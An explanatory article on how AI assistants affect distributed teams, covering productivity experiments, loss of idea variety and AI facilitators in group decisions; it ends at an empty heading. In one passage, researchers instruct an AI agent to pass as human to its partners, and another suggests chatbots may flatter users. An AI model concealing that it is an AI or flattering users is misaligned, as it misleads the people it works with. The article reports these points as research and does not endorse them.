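# Human–AI collaboration in distributed teams: decisions, division of labour, accountability and shared value

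## Distributed teams, AI assistants and what counts as value

A distributed team is a group of people who share a goal but work from different places, and often at different hours, mainly through digital tools such as chat, video calls and shared documents. Software firms and research groups worked this way long before the 2020 pandemic made it common in office work. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many of these teams have added assistants that run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write, code and operate other software. Researchers in human–AI collaboration study how people and such systems work together, and whether the result is better than either would manage alone.

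Research on human-AI teams has paid little attention to distance. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) applied a standard classification from psychology to 54 experiments. It sorts teams into colocated (close enough to talk face to face), distributed (most communication runs through computers) and mixed. The classification fitted badly because an AI has no obvious location, so they recorded whether the person and the AI were in the same room or environment. Thirty-four of the experiments paired one person with one AI, so there were no human teammates to be separated by distance. Many of the tasks were games or sorting objects into categories. Results from such pairs may hold for five people on three continents, but each time someone needs to argue why they would.

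### What distance makes harder

People who share an office learn who knows what without trying. They overhear a phone call, or notice whose desk others walk to. Psychologists call this mental directory transactive memory, and it spares everyone from knowing everything. Members of a distributed team have to build the directory from messages, and its gaps are hard to see. In a 2001 study of 13 dispersed teams, Catherine Cramton found that members often held different information without realising it. They also struggled to interpret silence, because an unanswered message might mean agreement, a holiday or a broken connection. She argued that people who cannot see a colleague's circumstances are more likely to blame a delay on the colleague's character, which is one way distance weakens trust.

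Time zones also delay work that must be done in sequence. When one member must finish before another can start and their working hours don't overlap, a question that would take a minute to answer in person has to wait until the next morning. Teams compensate by writing long handovers in which they try to answer questions in advance. Coordination cost is the time and effort spent fitting people's work together through messages, meetings, handovers and merging.

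Errors also spread further in distributed teams, because colleagues aren't in the same room to notice a mistake as it happens. They receive it inside a finished document, and someone has to look for it. Checking whether a piece of work is right takes skill as well as time, since a person who cannot read code cannot check it properly, however many hours they have.

*AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI had not removed these difficulties in one remote-first software organisation. The researchers interviewed 15 members in early 2023 and ten of them again in 2025. At first, the members hoped for an intelligent coordinator that would track progress and clarify who was doing what. By 2025 they were using tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot mostly to speed up their own coding, writing and documentation, and they still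 had the same trouble with communication and accountability. The sample is a small group of early enthusiasts, and interviews do not measure output, but the participants worked remotely on real projects, unlike those in most of the experiments.

### Three ways AI enters a team

In the first arrangement, each member has a private co-pilot, an AI assistant that serves one person and acts when asked. A typical example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) includes an analysis of about 105,000 North American chats from one week in February. Microsoft classified 49% of the use as support for analysis, problem-solving and similar thinking, 19% for working with other people, 17% for producing work and 15% for finding information. Colleagues normally see the results of these chats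 but not how they were produced.

A team can instead share one assistant. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) presented a version of the company's Claude model that joins channels in Slack, a workplace chat service. Each channel has a single Claude. Anyone in the channel can give it a task by typing its name, everyone can watch the work, and one person can continue a conversation that another started. It retains relevant information from the channel, and administrators can see a log of what it did and who asked. Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Tag*, distinguishes this from personal work on one's own files, for which the company sells other tools. Slack's owner, Salesforce, had a similar aim with Slack Code, which puts coding agents into channels. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) described the problem that most work with such agents has been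 between one person and one agent, out of everyone else's sight.

An AI teammate, as the term is used here, is an AI agent with its own account in a team's shared spaces, which several people instruct and which may act unprompted. Ando, a work chat service launched in September 2026, is built around such agents. Legouge (2026) reports in *Cette messagerie veut faire des agents IA de vrais collègues de travail* that they have their own identities, follow discussions, talk to one another and step in without being called on. Legouge wondered whether this would make work smoother or just add noise. A single setting can turn a shared assistant into an AI teammate. In Claude Tag's optional "ambient" mode, for example, Claude flags news from other channels and follows up on threads that have gone quiet.

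Private use is almost certainly the most common of the three, although the available surveys do not count them separately. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a tracking page for US employees, reports that 16% used AI at work daily in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put these figures at 10%, 23% and 45% a year earlier. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance, and adoption has grown faster in remote-capable jobs than in on-site ones, so members of distributed teams probably use AI much more than the average employee. Users still spend most of their workday without it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, cites a national tracker in which generative AI use accounted for 6.3% of all US work hours in May 2026.

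For shared assistants and AI teammates the evidence is thinner, and much of it comes from companies with something to sell:

- In Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), from a firm that offers AI training, 16% of workers said they use the agentic tools (ones that carry out several steps by themselves) to which they have access.
- Microsoft counted 15 times as many active agents in its office software in March 2026 as a year before, but did not give the starting number.
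- Atlassian's *The State of Teams 2026* (2026), from a maker of teamwork software, found that 15% of knowledge workers regard AI as a teammate, against 28% who call it an assistant and 35% a tool. This is a question about attitude. Someone may well think of a private chatbot as a teammate.
- Anthropic attributed 65% of its product team's code to an internal version of Claude Tag, which shows what is possible among people who build the thing.

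An independent survey, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), comes closest to showing who does the work. In July 2026, 20% of the 1,106 employed US adults surveyed reported that AI now does at least one task that they or their team once gave to a coworker or contractor. This shift can happen even when people use only private co-pilots.

### What counts as value

Claims that AI "adds value" to a team depend on where one thinks value comes from. In *Evolving to a New Dominant Logic for Marketing* (2004), the marketing scholars Stephen Vargo and Robert Lusch argued that value arises when someone uses what a firm provides in their own circumstances, so the firm can only offer a value proposition. They rejected the view that a manufacturer puts value into a product and a customer uses it up. Their service-dominant logic defines service as applying knowledge and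 skill for someone else's benefit, and treats physical goods as one way of delivering it.

Value co-creation is the idea that those who make something and those who use it create its value jointly. In their 2004 article, Vargo and Lusch called the customer a co-producer. They later changed this to co-creator of value, because "co-producer" suggested a customer helping out on the production line. By 2016 they had widened the claim to many actors, always including the one who benefits.

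Loïc Plé and Rubén Chumpitaz Cáceres proposed value co-destruction in 2010 as a counterpart to the awkwardly optimistic theory that every exchange creates value. In value co-destruction, an interaction leaves at least one party worse off because someone misuses the available resources, by accident or on purpose. The idea also applies within a team, since colleagues use each other's documents. When Atlassian asked about low-quality AI output, the most common complaint was extra work for people who were not responsible for it.

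Value in this sense is hard to measure because it depends on each user's situation. Researchers therefore measure something narrower, and they use "value" to mean four different things.

Output per worker is the easiest to count, as tasks finished or hours per task. Judged quality is a rating, usually from experts who do not have to use the work. *Harnessing Abundance* (Kalman and Wan, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment that shows why the two should be recorded separately and why ratings need careful interpretation. The experiment compared consultants with and without GPT-4, using 758 participants from Boston Consulting Group. On 18 creative and analytical tasks, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. On a further business case, which required combining interviews with spreadsheet data, they reached the correct answer less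 often than the control group. The model is now several generations old and newer ones may perform differently, but speed, judged quality and correctness still need to be distinguished.

The third measure is the response of users or customers, such as sales, complaints, or whether people keep using a feature. It comes closest to what Vargo and Lusch meant by value, but it requires a product that real people use, which a two-hour experiment seldom has.

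The last is the net gain after coordination and checking costs. In hours, for a whole team:

net gain = time saved in making − added coordination − added checking − rework

The last three terms often fall on somebody other than the person who saved the time. They can be expected to grow if, as Kalman and Wan argue in a conceptual paper, the bottleneck moves to evaluating and integrating drafts and ideas once these become plentiful. Survey results loosely fit this pattern. Of the executives Atlassian questioned, 89% thought AI had increased the speed of work and 48% thought it had improved collaboration. Most people who use AI frequently told Gallup that it had not changed their collaboration, although they spent less time searching and writing (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Epoch AI's respondents reported that about one in six AI-assisted tasks now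 takes longer than before. All these findings rest on people's impressions of their own work, and workers who save time may never learn that a colleague lost some as a result.

### A week in a five-person team

In an invented example, a team builds scheduling software for small clinics. The product lead and the designer live in Lisbon, two engineers in Bengaluru, and the customer researcher in Vancouver. Working hours in Lisbon and Bengaluru overlap by about three hours a day. Lisbon and Vancouver overlap by one hour if the researcher starts early, and Bengaluru and Vancouver don't overlap at all. This week, the team is working on a text message that reminds patients of their appointments.

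Without co-pilots, the researcher spends Monday reading interviews with a dozen clinics and writes a two-page summary. In a call on Tuesday, while she is asleep, the other four decide that patients may cancel by replying to the text. The lead writes a specification, the designer draws the screens, and both send their work to the engineers in Bengaluru for Wednesday morning. The engineers notice that the specification doesn't cover a patient who cancels an hour beforehand, and nobody awake knows what should happen. On Thursday morning they read the reply from Vancouver, which explains that clinics cannot refill a slot at such short notice, so late cancellations must go through the receptionist. The engineers finish the code, one reviews the other's work, and it is tested in Lisbon on Friday before it ships.

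If each of the five has a private co-pilot, the researcher gets her summary within minutes on Monday. It leaves out the remark about short notice and states that clinics want patients to be able to cancel at any time. It reads well, so she only skims it before posting. On Tuesday the lead's co-pilot expands it into a nine-page specification that lets patients cancel right up to the appointment. It leaves no gaps for the engineers to ask about. By Wednesday evening they have far more code than usual, and reviewing it takes most of Thursday. The feature passes testing against the specification in Lisbon and ships a day early. The following week clinics complain about empty slots, and the team rebuilds the cancellation rule.

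| Hours across the team (invented) | Without co-pilots | With co-pilots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making: summary, specification, screens, code | 34 | 16 |
| Coordination: calls, messages, handovers | 9 | 8 |
| Checking: review and testing | 6 | 11 |
| Rework the following week | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 49 | 44 |

Output per worker rose a lot, and a judge comparing the two specifications would probably prefer the longer one, but the clinics were worse off. The team saved 18 hours producing the work, for a net saving of five; with a correct summary it would have been 14. The engineers didn't ask their question in the second week. It had taken a day in the first, but it was the only check on what the clinics needed. The team made a decision about late cancellations in the first week, whereas in the second a co-pilot filled the gap and nobody noticed there was a decision to make. A shared assistant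 with access to the raw interviews might have answered the Bengaluru team hours before Vancouver woke up, but one with only the summary would have given everyone the same wrong answer.

The researcher's mistake is an example of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI output that a reasonable check would have caught. She had the interviews and could have found the error by checking them for a few minutes. Such lapses are much harder to measure across many people than to spot in a story.

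Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI cannot be entirely responsible for what it does. The duty to answer for the empty slots therefore lies somewhere among five people, four of whom can cite a document that a colleague sent them.

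## What teams produce with AI: speed, quality and variety

Most research on AI and productivity compares people who have an AI assistant with people who don't. Team members already have colleagues, so it is more useful for them to know how AI compares with a colleague, or what it adds to working with one. Two large experiments addressed this by randomly assigning people to human or AI partners. In both, the human partners worked together online, so the results apply to distributed teams better than most findings do.

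### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Procter & Gamble sells household goods such as nappies and razors. Small groups of commercial and research-and-development (R&D) staff come up with its early product ideas, and senior managers had noticed that the two sides struggled to find time to meet and thought differently when they did. Between May and July 2024, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran one-day online workshops there with 791 professionals. They published the results in the journal *Organization Science* in 2026 as *The Cybernetic Teammate*. (Their 2025 preprint gave the number as 776, which is how many supplied complete data, including the final survey.)

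The researchers assigned each person to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one commercial and one R&D member. They met on Microsoft Teams, as is normal at the company, and one of them shared a screen. The researchers kept Europe and the Americas separate to let partners work at the same hours, so the experiment covers distance but not time-zone gaps. The AI was a chat tool running on GPT-4, or GPT-4o in July, and its users had an hour of training.

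Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit. They wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts with business and technology backgrounds then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how. The table shows how quality and emotion differed from those of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread.

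| | Proposals | Quality (SD) | In the top tenth | Average length (words) | Change in positive emotions (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 381 | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | 412 | +0.27 |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | 886 | +0.46 |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | 925 | +0.64 |

AI raised the quality of solo work by 0.37 SD, or about 9.6% on the judges' scale. Pairs with AI were only 0.15 SD better than pairs without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). The second comparison is the relevant one for an existing team considering AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take the gap between the two gains as a rough sign that 60% of the solo gain came from AI doing what a human teammate would otherwise have done. They call this split indicative, and the 0.15 SD estimate is too noisy to support a stronger claim.

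Pairs with AI did best at the top end, where they were almost three times as likely as people working alone without AI to land in the top tenth. The comparison with pairs without AI is again inconclusive.

Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, so the judges might have rewarded polish. The researchers found no link between length and score among people without AI, but those people wrote about 400 words on average, so this is limited evidence about 900-word proposals. A better argument against the polish explanation is that the five initial ideas were stronger with AI before anyone had written one up.

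In the 2025 preprint, people with AI spent 16.4% less time on the task when working alone and 12.7% less when working in pairs. These figures deserve less weight than the quality scores because the main text of the 2026 article no longer includes time among the outcomes.

AI also narrowed the gap between R&D and commercial staff. Without it, R&D staff working alone mostly proposed technical solutions, and commercial staff proposed market-oriented ones. With it, judges rated the two groups' proposals as similarly technical. Pairs without AI tended to produce either mainly technical or mainly market-oriented proposals, perhaps because one partner dominated, while the proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly between the two. Among employees who seldom worked on new products, pairs without AI did no better than individuals without it, but individuals with AI gained 0.32 SD.

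People with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the task than people without it. Their anxiety, frustration and distress fell by about 0.23 SD relative to the solo group without AI. People with AI were also less confident, and 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect to place in the top tenth. These results come from one day with a tool that many participants were learning to use, and the researchers warn against using them to predict how people would feel after months. They add that some friction between colleagues may be good for ideas.

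### Generating ideas and choosing between them

The pairs without AI were best at recognising their own best idea. They picked the highest-rated of their five about half the time, compared with 37% for people using AI and 20% expected by chance. The ideas produced with AI were good enough that the chosen ones still scored higher. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI improves the ideas and that human judgement remains valuable for choosing among them. But people made the choice in every condition and may not have asked the AI about it, so the study shows only that people chose somewhat worse after working with AI. The researchers suggest that chatbots flatter their users, or that people understand an idea less well when they didn't develop it themselves, but they tested neither explanation.

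In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked at this more directly by varying when teams could use an AI model, DeepSeek V3.2. In February and March 2026, they gave 148 three-person teams of students at a Chinese university 40 minutes to invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Teammates sat at partitioned desks and could communicate only by text chat. Teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best, and 10 on a final review.

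On a roughly seven-point scale, expert raters gave teams without AI an average of 4.39. Teams with AI during the first stage averaged 4.88, a gain of 0.83 SD, and teams with AI throughout did no better. Teams with AI only in the second stage averaged 4.52, which was statistically indistinguishable from the average for teams without AI.

The logs contain a possible explanation. With early access, teams ended the first stage with about 20 different ideas instead of four, and cut them down to fewer than three proposals. The best few of 20 ideas will usually be better than the best few of four, even if the average idea is no better. Teams that first got the AI in the second stage used it to look for more ideas when they had little time left to compare them. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but the proposals were no better. In the model that Huang and colleagues propose,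 teams compare early ideas before choosing which to keep, but add late ones without examining them, which leaves less time to develop the others.

This may also explain why AI helped these teams so much more than the pairs at Procter & Gamble, where everyone had to write exactly five ideas and so couldn't benefit from having more to choose from. These teams were also made up of students and used a newer model, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

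A team using AI can have more ideas in total but fewer of its own. Early access to AI cut the number of ideas that team members drafted themselves from 3.9 to 1.3. *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025) also found, in a brainstorming experiment with 24 people, that adding AI to groups of three reduced the number of human ideas and didn't significantly change their quality. The sample is too small to settle much, but the drop in human ideas matters if the AI gives every team the same ideas.

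### Advertisements made with a person or with an AI

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested their teams' work on real readers as well as on raters. In October 2024 they recruited 2,234 people in the US through an online platform and paired each with either another participant or an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared online workspace to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only a human could submit an ad. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had, and they instructed the agent to pass as human, but 94.5% of the people paired with it realised it was an AI.

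The teams made 11,024 ads in total. People working with AI submitted 5.8 ads each, 50% more than the 3.9 from people working with another person. Two-person teams still made more ads per team, at 7.6, because both members contributed.

About 1,200 other people rated the ads on seven-point scales. They scored the text from human–AI teams 0.33 points higher and the images 0.13 points lower, and were equally likely to say they would click. The weakness in images may well have disappeared with newer models.

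People also let an AI partner do more of the work than a human partner. The AI wrote 58% of the text in human–AI teams, while a human partner's share is 50% on average by definition, and people working with AI made 62% fewer edits by hand. Those who delegated more produced better text and more similar ads, but their images were no better. These are correlations, so the delegation may not have caused the differences.

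In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared almost 5 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally. Each extra point of rated text quality was associated with about seven more clicks per 100,000 appearances, compared with a base of roughly 150. Each extra point of image quality lowered the cost per click by 29 cents, or 2.5%. Text from human–AI teams was rated only a third of a point higher, which amounts to about two more clicks per 100,000 appearances. X's software chose who saw each ad, so small differences are hard to interpret, but the results don't suggest that readers cared much whether a person or an AI had helped to make it.

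### Better on average, and more alike

Homogenisation means that the outputs of different people or teams grow more alike. Ju and Aral measured it by converting each ad's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They found that ads from human–AI teams were closer to their group's average than ads from human pairs were. The proposals written with AI at Procter & Gamble also resembled one another more, according to an endnote in the 2026 article.

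In a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people wrote short stories, some with ideas from a language model. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a paper about AI in research teams, summarises the result as higher individual creativity but less diversity across the stories. It treats this as an analogy for research teams, not as evidence about them, which seems right because the writers worked alone and had no shared goal. Each writer had a good reason to use the model's ideas, and the loss of diversity showed only when someone compared all the stories.

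How much variety a group loses depends on how many of its members use the same AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define variety as the average difference between two pieces of work picked at random. If a share *x* of people use AI, then

variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

*H* is the average difference between two pieces made without AI, *A* the difference between two made with it, and *M* the difference between one of each. If one person in five uses AI, only 4% of the random pairs consist of two AI-assisted pieces, but if four in five use it, 64% do. A group may therefore lose little variety at first, and can even gain some if the AI's ideas are unlike what people would have written. The loss comes later, once most members use the same tool.

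Nguyen and colleagues tested this with the AI model Qwen3 and online workers, who wrote either scientific hypotheses or very short stories. They collected 50 pieces for each combination of task and way of working. As the share of AI users rose, average quality went up and variety generally went down. Both changes were largest when the AI wrote the whole piece. Variety fell less, but was still below the human-only level, when people edited the AI's draft or wrote their own for the AI to finish. Having people write first gave higher quality than having them edit, but saved hardly any time.

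Ideas can become more alike and still differ in quality. At Procter & Gamble, the gap between the best and worst of each set of five ideas was about the same with AI as without. The harm comes from duplication, which leaves fewer different ideas to choose from. In an invented example, a company asks 20 people for one idea each and will build only the best. Quality follows a bell curve with an SD of 1 point, so the best of 20 unrelated ideas is on average 1.87 points above the mean. With AI, the average idea improves by 0.8 points, but the 20 people hand in only four different ideas, each in five nearly identical versions. The best of four is on average 1.03 points above the new mean, or 1.83 above the old one, which is slightly worse than the result without AI.

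| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality of an idea | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Different ideas among the 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Expected quality of the best idea | 5.0 + 1.87 = 6.9 | 5.8 + 1.03 = 6.8 |

Every contributor can expect to do better while the company's product is no better than before, but only if the duplication is severe. With ten different ideas among the 20, the best would score about 7.3 and the company would gain from AI. It also matters whether the company needs one outstanding idea or 20 decent ones, because similarity is harmless or even useful in routine documents such as meeting notes.

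The student teams with early access to AI had five times as many different ideas as those without. This is consistent with the points above because it measures variety within a team rather than across teams. If ten teams put the same question to the same model, each may get a long and varied list that largely matches the other nine. Members of a distributed team are in much the same position when they prepare for a call separately with private AI assistants. If their suggestions agree, they may treat the agreement as independent support even though the suggestions come from a single source.

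The order of work seems to be the easiest thing to change. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote creative metaphors. When AI supplied the ideas, the writers' individual ratings generally rose, but variety across the group shrank. The group kept its variety when people came up with their own ideas and used AI only to refine them. The non-native speakers had contributed more variety than the native speakers, but this difference disappeared when AI supplied the ideas. For an international team, this is a reason to have everyone write down their own ideas before opening the assistant, in their first language if they like. Ju and Aral similarly suggest that people brainstorm without AI and then use it to carry out the ideas. Nobody has yet shown that teams keep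 up this habit under deadline.

### Can one person with AI replace a pair?

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the Procter & Gamble study, wrote in a blog post also called *The Cybernetic Teammate* that one person with AI "could match what previously required two-person collaboration". This is a fair description of average quality on that day's task, although the margins of error allow a modest difference in either direction. It doesn't hold for quantity in the advertising experiment, where one person with AI made about three quarters as many ads as two people.

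Both experiments also compared AI with a fairly weak kind of team. Most of the pairs at Procter & Gamble barely knew each other and worked together for only a day. They had little time to learn each other's strengths, which is much of the value of a long-standing team. Neither experiment tested what happens when a company replaces one of two experienced colleagues with AI.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They studied one company, one early stage of product development and one generation of models, and left out the rework and drawn-out coordination of a real project. Teams of more than two, or of people with similar expertise, might respond differently. The study could also understate AI's benefits, since the participants had little practice in prompting and the tool wasn't designed for groups. No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2026, and the study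 by Huang and colleagues is probably the closest follow-up.

Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone without AI, so they can't say how much of the 50% came from the AI and how much from not having to coordinate with another person. Neither their experiment nor the one at Procter & Gamble tested AI alone. This matters because many Procter & Gamble participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their proposals, and because a meta-analysis found that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), pairs of AI agents beat pairs of people on all three standard creativity tasks, and a single AI did so on two. When one person with AI matches two people, some of that result may therefore be the AI's own performance.

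People may not be the best at short creative tasks, and adding more people doesn't necessarily help. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports lower creativity scores for human teams of six than for teams of three, and larger teams of AI agents also did worse. The case for having a team is stronger later in a project, when someone has to build the product, discover what the plan left out and keep the product running.

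*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes one engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco who built a digital signature service with four AI agents in August and September 2025. The bank had planned the project for four people over six sprints (fixed work periods, here of three weeks). The engineer finished in three sprints and accepted 90% of the AI's code on first review without structural changes. The team recorded one defect during final validation and none after the service went into production.

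The result is impressive, but it is compared with a plan, not with four people who had the same tools. The study also covers a single case, and an engineer-researcher working inside the project collected the data. An accessibility specialist signed off each feature and human reviewers checked the software before release, so the engineer did not work entirely alone. Output rose, but each story still took 15 to 20 days, which Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute to waiting for approvals and handovers. They conclude that the arrangement depended on the engineer's experience, which included four years with the bank's systems. Undocumented details of those systems were the most frequent cause of rework, and the engineer no longer had teammates who might have known them.

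## How AI changes the pooling of information in team decisions

Colleagues who know something the documents leave out can improve a decision only if they mention it. Psychologists study how often people do this with the hidden profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In this task, a group must choose between options, and the facts that all members know make an inferior option look best. Each member also knows facts that the others don't. The group can identify the best option only by pooling these facts, but groups usually choose wrongly.

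In 2007, Felix Brodbeck and colleagues traced the failure to three habits. Members bargain over their initial preferences and look for a majority instead of comparing what they know. They talk mostly about facts that everyone already knows. They also trust a fact more when another member confirms it, which can't happen when only one member knows it.

Teams tend to discuss what everyone already knows, partly because more people can bring it up. Suppose each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all three then has a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Distributed teams, such as those Cramton studied, probably have more facts known to only one member than teams in one office do.

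### Choosing a pilot with a chatbot

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members*, tested whether an AI helps teams. They put 215 German-speaking students into 81 teams, which acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The teams talked in person in a laboratory for up to 30 minutes, so the study did not test remote work. The AI was Alex, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 that teams consulted on a laptop.

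There were ten facts about each candidate. All three information sheets contained the same 16 facts, and each sheet added eight that appeared on no other. The best candidate, Gamma, looked worst to anyone who counted the facts on a single sheet:

| | Gamma | Each of the three rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten facts | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| The six facts on one sheet | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

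Some teams of three had no AI. Other teams of three had Alex, an AI that had all 40 facts. The remaining teams had only two people, and Alex had the sheet that a third person would have held. The researchers told participants that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

| | No AI | Fully informed AI | Partly informed AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Shared facts mentioned | 57.6% | 81.5% | 86.1% |
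| Unshared facts mentioned | 39.0% | 78.7% | 57.6% |
| Teams that followed the AI's advice | – | 79% | 41% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28.0% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

Teams guessing at random would have picked Gamma 25% of the time. Only the fully informed AI made a clear difference, and almost a third of the teams that had it still chose wrongly, even though it recommended the right candidate. Some of the gain may have come from having a complete list on a screen, since participants had memorised their sheets before the discussion and teams without Alex had to rely on memory.

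Zercher and colleagues measured the bias towards common knowledge as

bias = shared facts mentioned (%) ÷ (shared facts mentioned (%) + unshared facts mentioned (%))

Bias toward shared facts can be measured by dividing the percentage of shared facts a team raised by the sum of the percentages of shared and unshared facts it raised. A result of 50% means no bias. The result was 57.6 / (57.6 + 39.0), or 60%, without AI, 81.5 / (81.5 + 78.7), or 51%, with the fully informed AI, and 86.1 / (86.1 + 57.6), or 60%, with the partly informed AI. Teams with the partly informed AI raised about 14 of the 24 unshared facts, compared with nine in teams without AI, but the ratio stayed the same because they also raised more of the shared facts.

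### Why more discussion didn't help

Teams with the partly informed AI had the most intense discussions, measured by the number of facts mentioned or repeated per person. However, these teams had two people instead of three. Per team, they discussed about as much as teams with the fully informed AI and 37% more than teams with no AI, but they did not make better decisions.

One reason is that Alex recommended the wrong candidate. It didn't make anything up, since Gamma, the right choice, does look worst on a single sheet. Most teams rightly rejected the recommendation, but they don't seem to have made good use of Alex's facts. Only five of the 22 teams that got Alex to list everything it had chose Gamma, compared with 18 of 22 teams with the fully informed AI.

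Zercher and colleagues attribute this to the need for confirmation. A team member could confirm anything the fully informed AI said, because it was also on somebody's sheet, but nobody could confirm the eight facts that only the partly informed AI had. Teams questioned the partly informed AI's answers more often and rated their trust in it slightly lower, at 3.21 out of 5 against 3.47. This explanation is plausible, but participants rated their trust after the discussion, so they may have trusted the partly informed AI less because its advice looked wrong.

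The teams then relied on their initial preferences. In all eight teams that correctly chose Gamma with the partly informed AI, at least one of the two people had preferred it before the discussion. The same was true of six of the seven successful teams without AI. With the fully informed AI, success didn't depend on either person preferring Gamma at the start.

Another possible explanation is that these teams had enough facts but weighed them badly. Suppose each good attribute counts as +1 and each bad one as −1. If the teams mentioned facts about all four candidates equally often, the percentages above imply that Gamma led each rival by nearly two points on average. With the fully informed AI, the lead would have been about four and a half points. A two-point lead is easy to lose if people mention more good attributes of the candidates they already like.

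Comparing teams that had the partly informed AI with teams that had no AI also tests the effect of replacing a colleague with a chatbot. Teams of two people and a chatbot did as well as teams of three people, but both did about as well as chance, and with so few teams the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

### Newer models as facilitators

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison using a current model, with one fully informed AI and one partly informed. Later experiments have instead mostly tested whether an AI that has none of the facts can get people to share theirs.

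*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger of two such experiments, with 281 groups of five people across the US. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Every member's facts favoured Myloria, but the best choice was Eldoron. In some groups GPT-4o acted as facilitator and posted a message every 90 seconds, typically to draw out a quiet member or keep a tally of pros and cons.

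Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator raised on average 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. But only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator and 30% of those with a human one. These differences in choice could easily be due to chance.

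Groups evidently faced obstacles beyond sharing information. A simple count of the facts raised would have put Eldoron first in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o, but only 23% chose it. At least 40% of the groups therefore raised enough facts to favour Eldoron and still picked another city. Alsobay and colleagues also found that choices were more closely tied to what groups had heard about Myloria, the early favourite, than to what they had heard about Eldoron.

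A year later, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a much better result with GPT-5 in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 online groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post, again by text chat. After each new message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate, and it intervened only if a score was high enough, rather than on a schedule. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without a facilitator and 56.5% of groups with one.

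The newer model may explain the improvement, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Córdova and colleagues gave each member facts that pointed to a different candidate. With three members and three candidates, one person in each group should have started out leaning towards the right one, whereas everyone in the earlier experiment leaned the wrong way. Their measure of success also required a unanimous vote, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from winning over a last dissenter. Groups with a facilitator shared only a little more information. They raised at most 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one.

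Some groups shared one facilitator that everyone could see, while in others each member had a private one. The two arrangements did equally well, with 26 of 46 groups correct in each. Private facilitators halved the repetition of common knowledge, after allowing for the length and breadth of the discussion, but only the shared facilitator significantly increased the number of private facts that people revealed. Participants also rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and some of those with private ones disliked that teammates were getting different messages.

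An AI facilitator that needs only the conversation suits teams that can't let an AI read confidential files. But the study's participants were strangers who met once, and their task had a correct answer. Replacing people with AI agents wouldn't avoid the difficulty of pooling information, since *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that groups of agents fail at such tasks too.

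### What the AI can read

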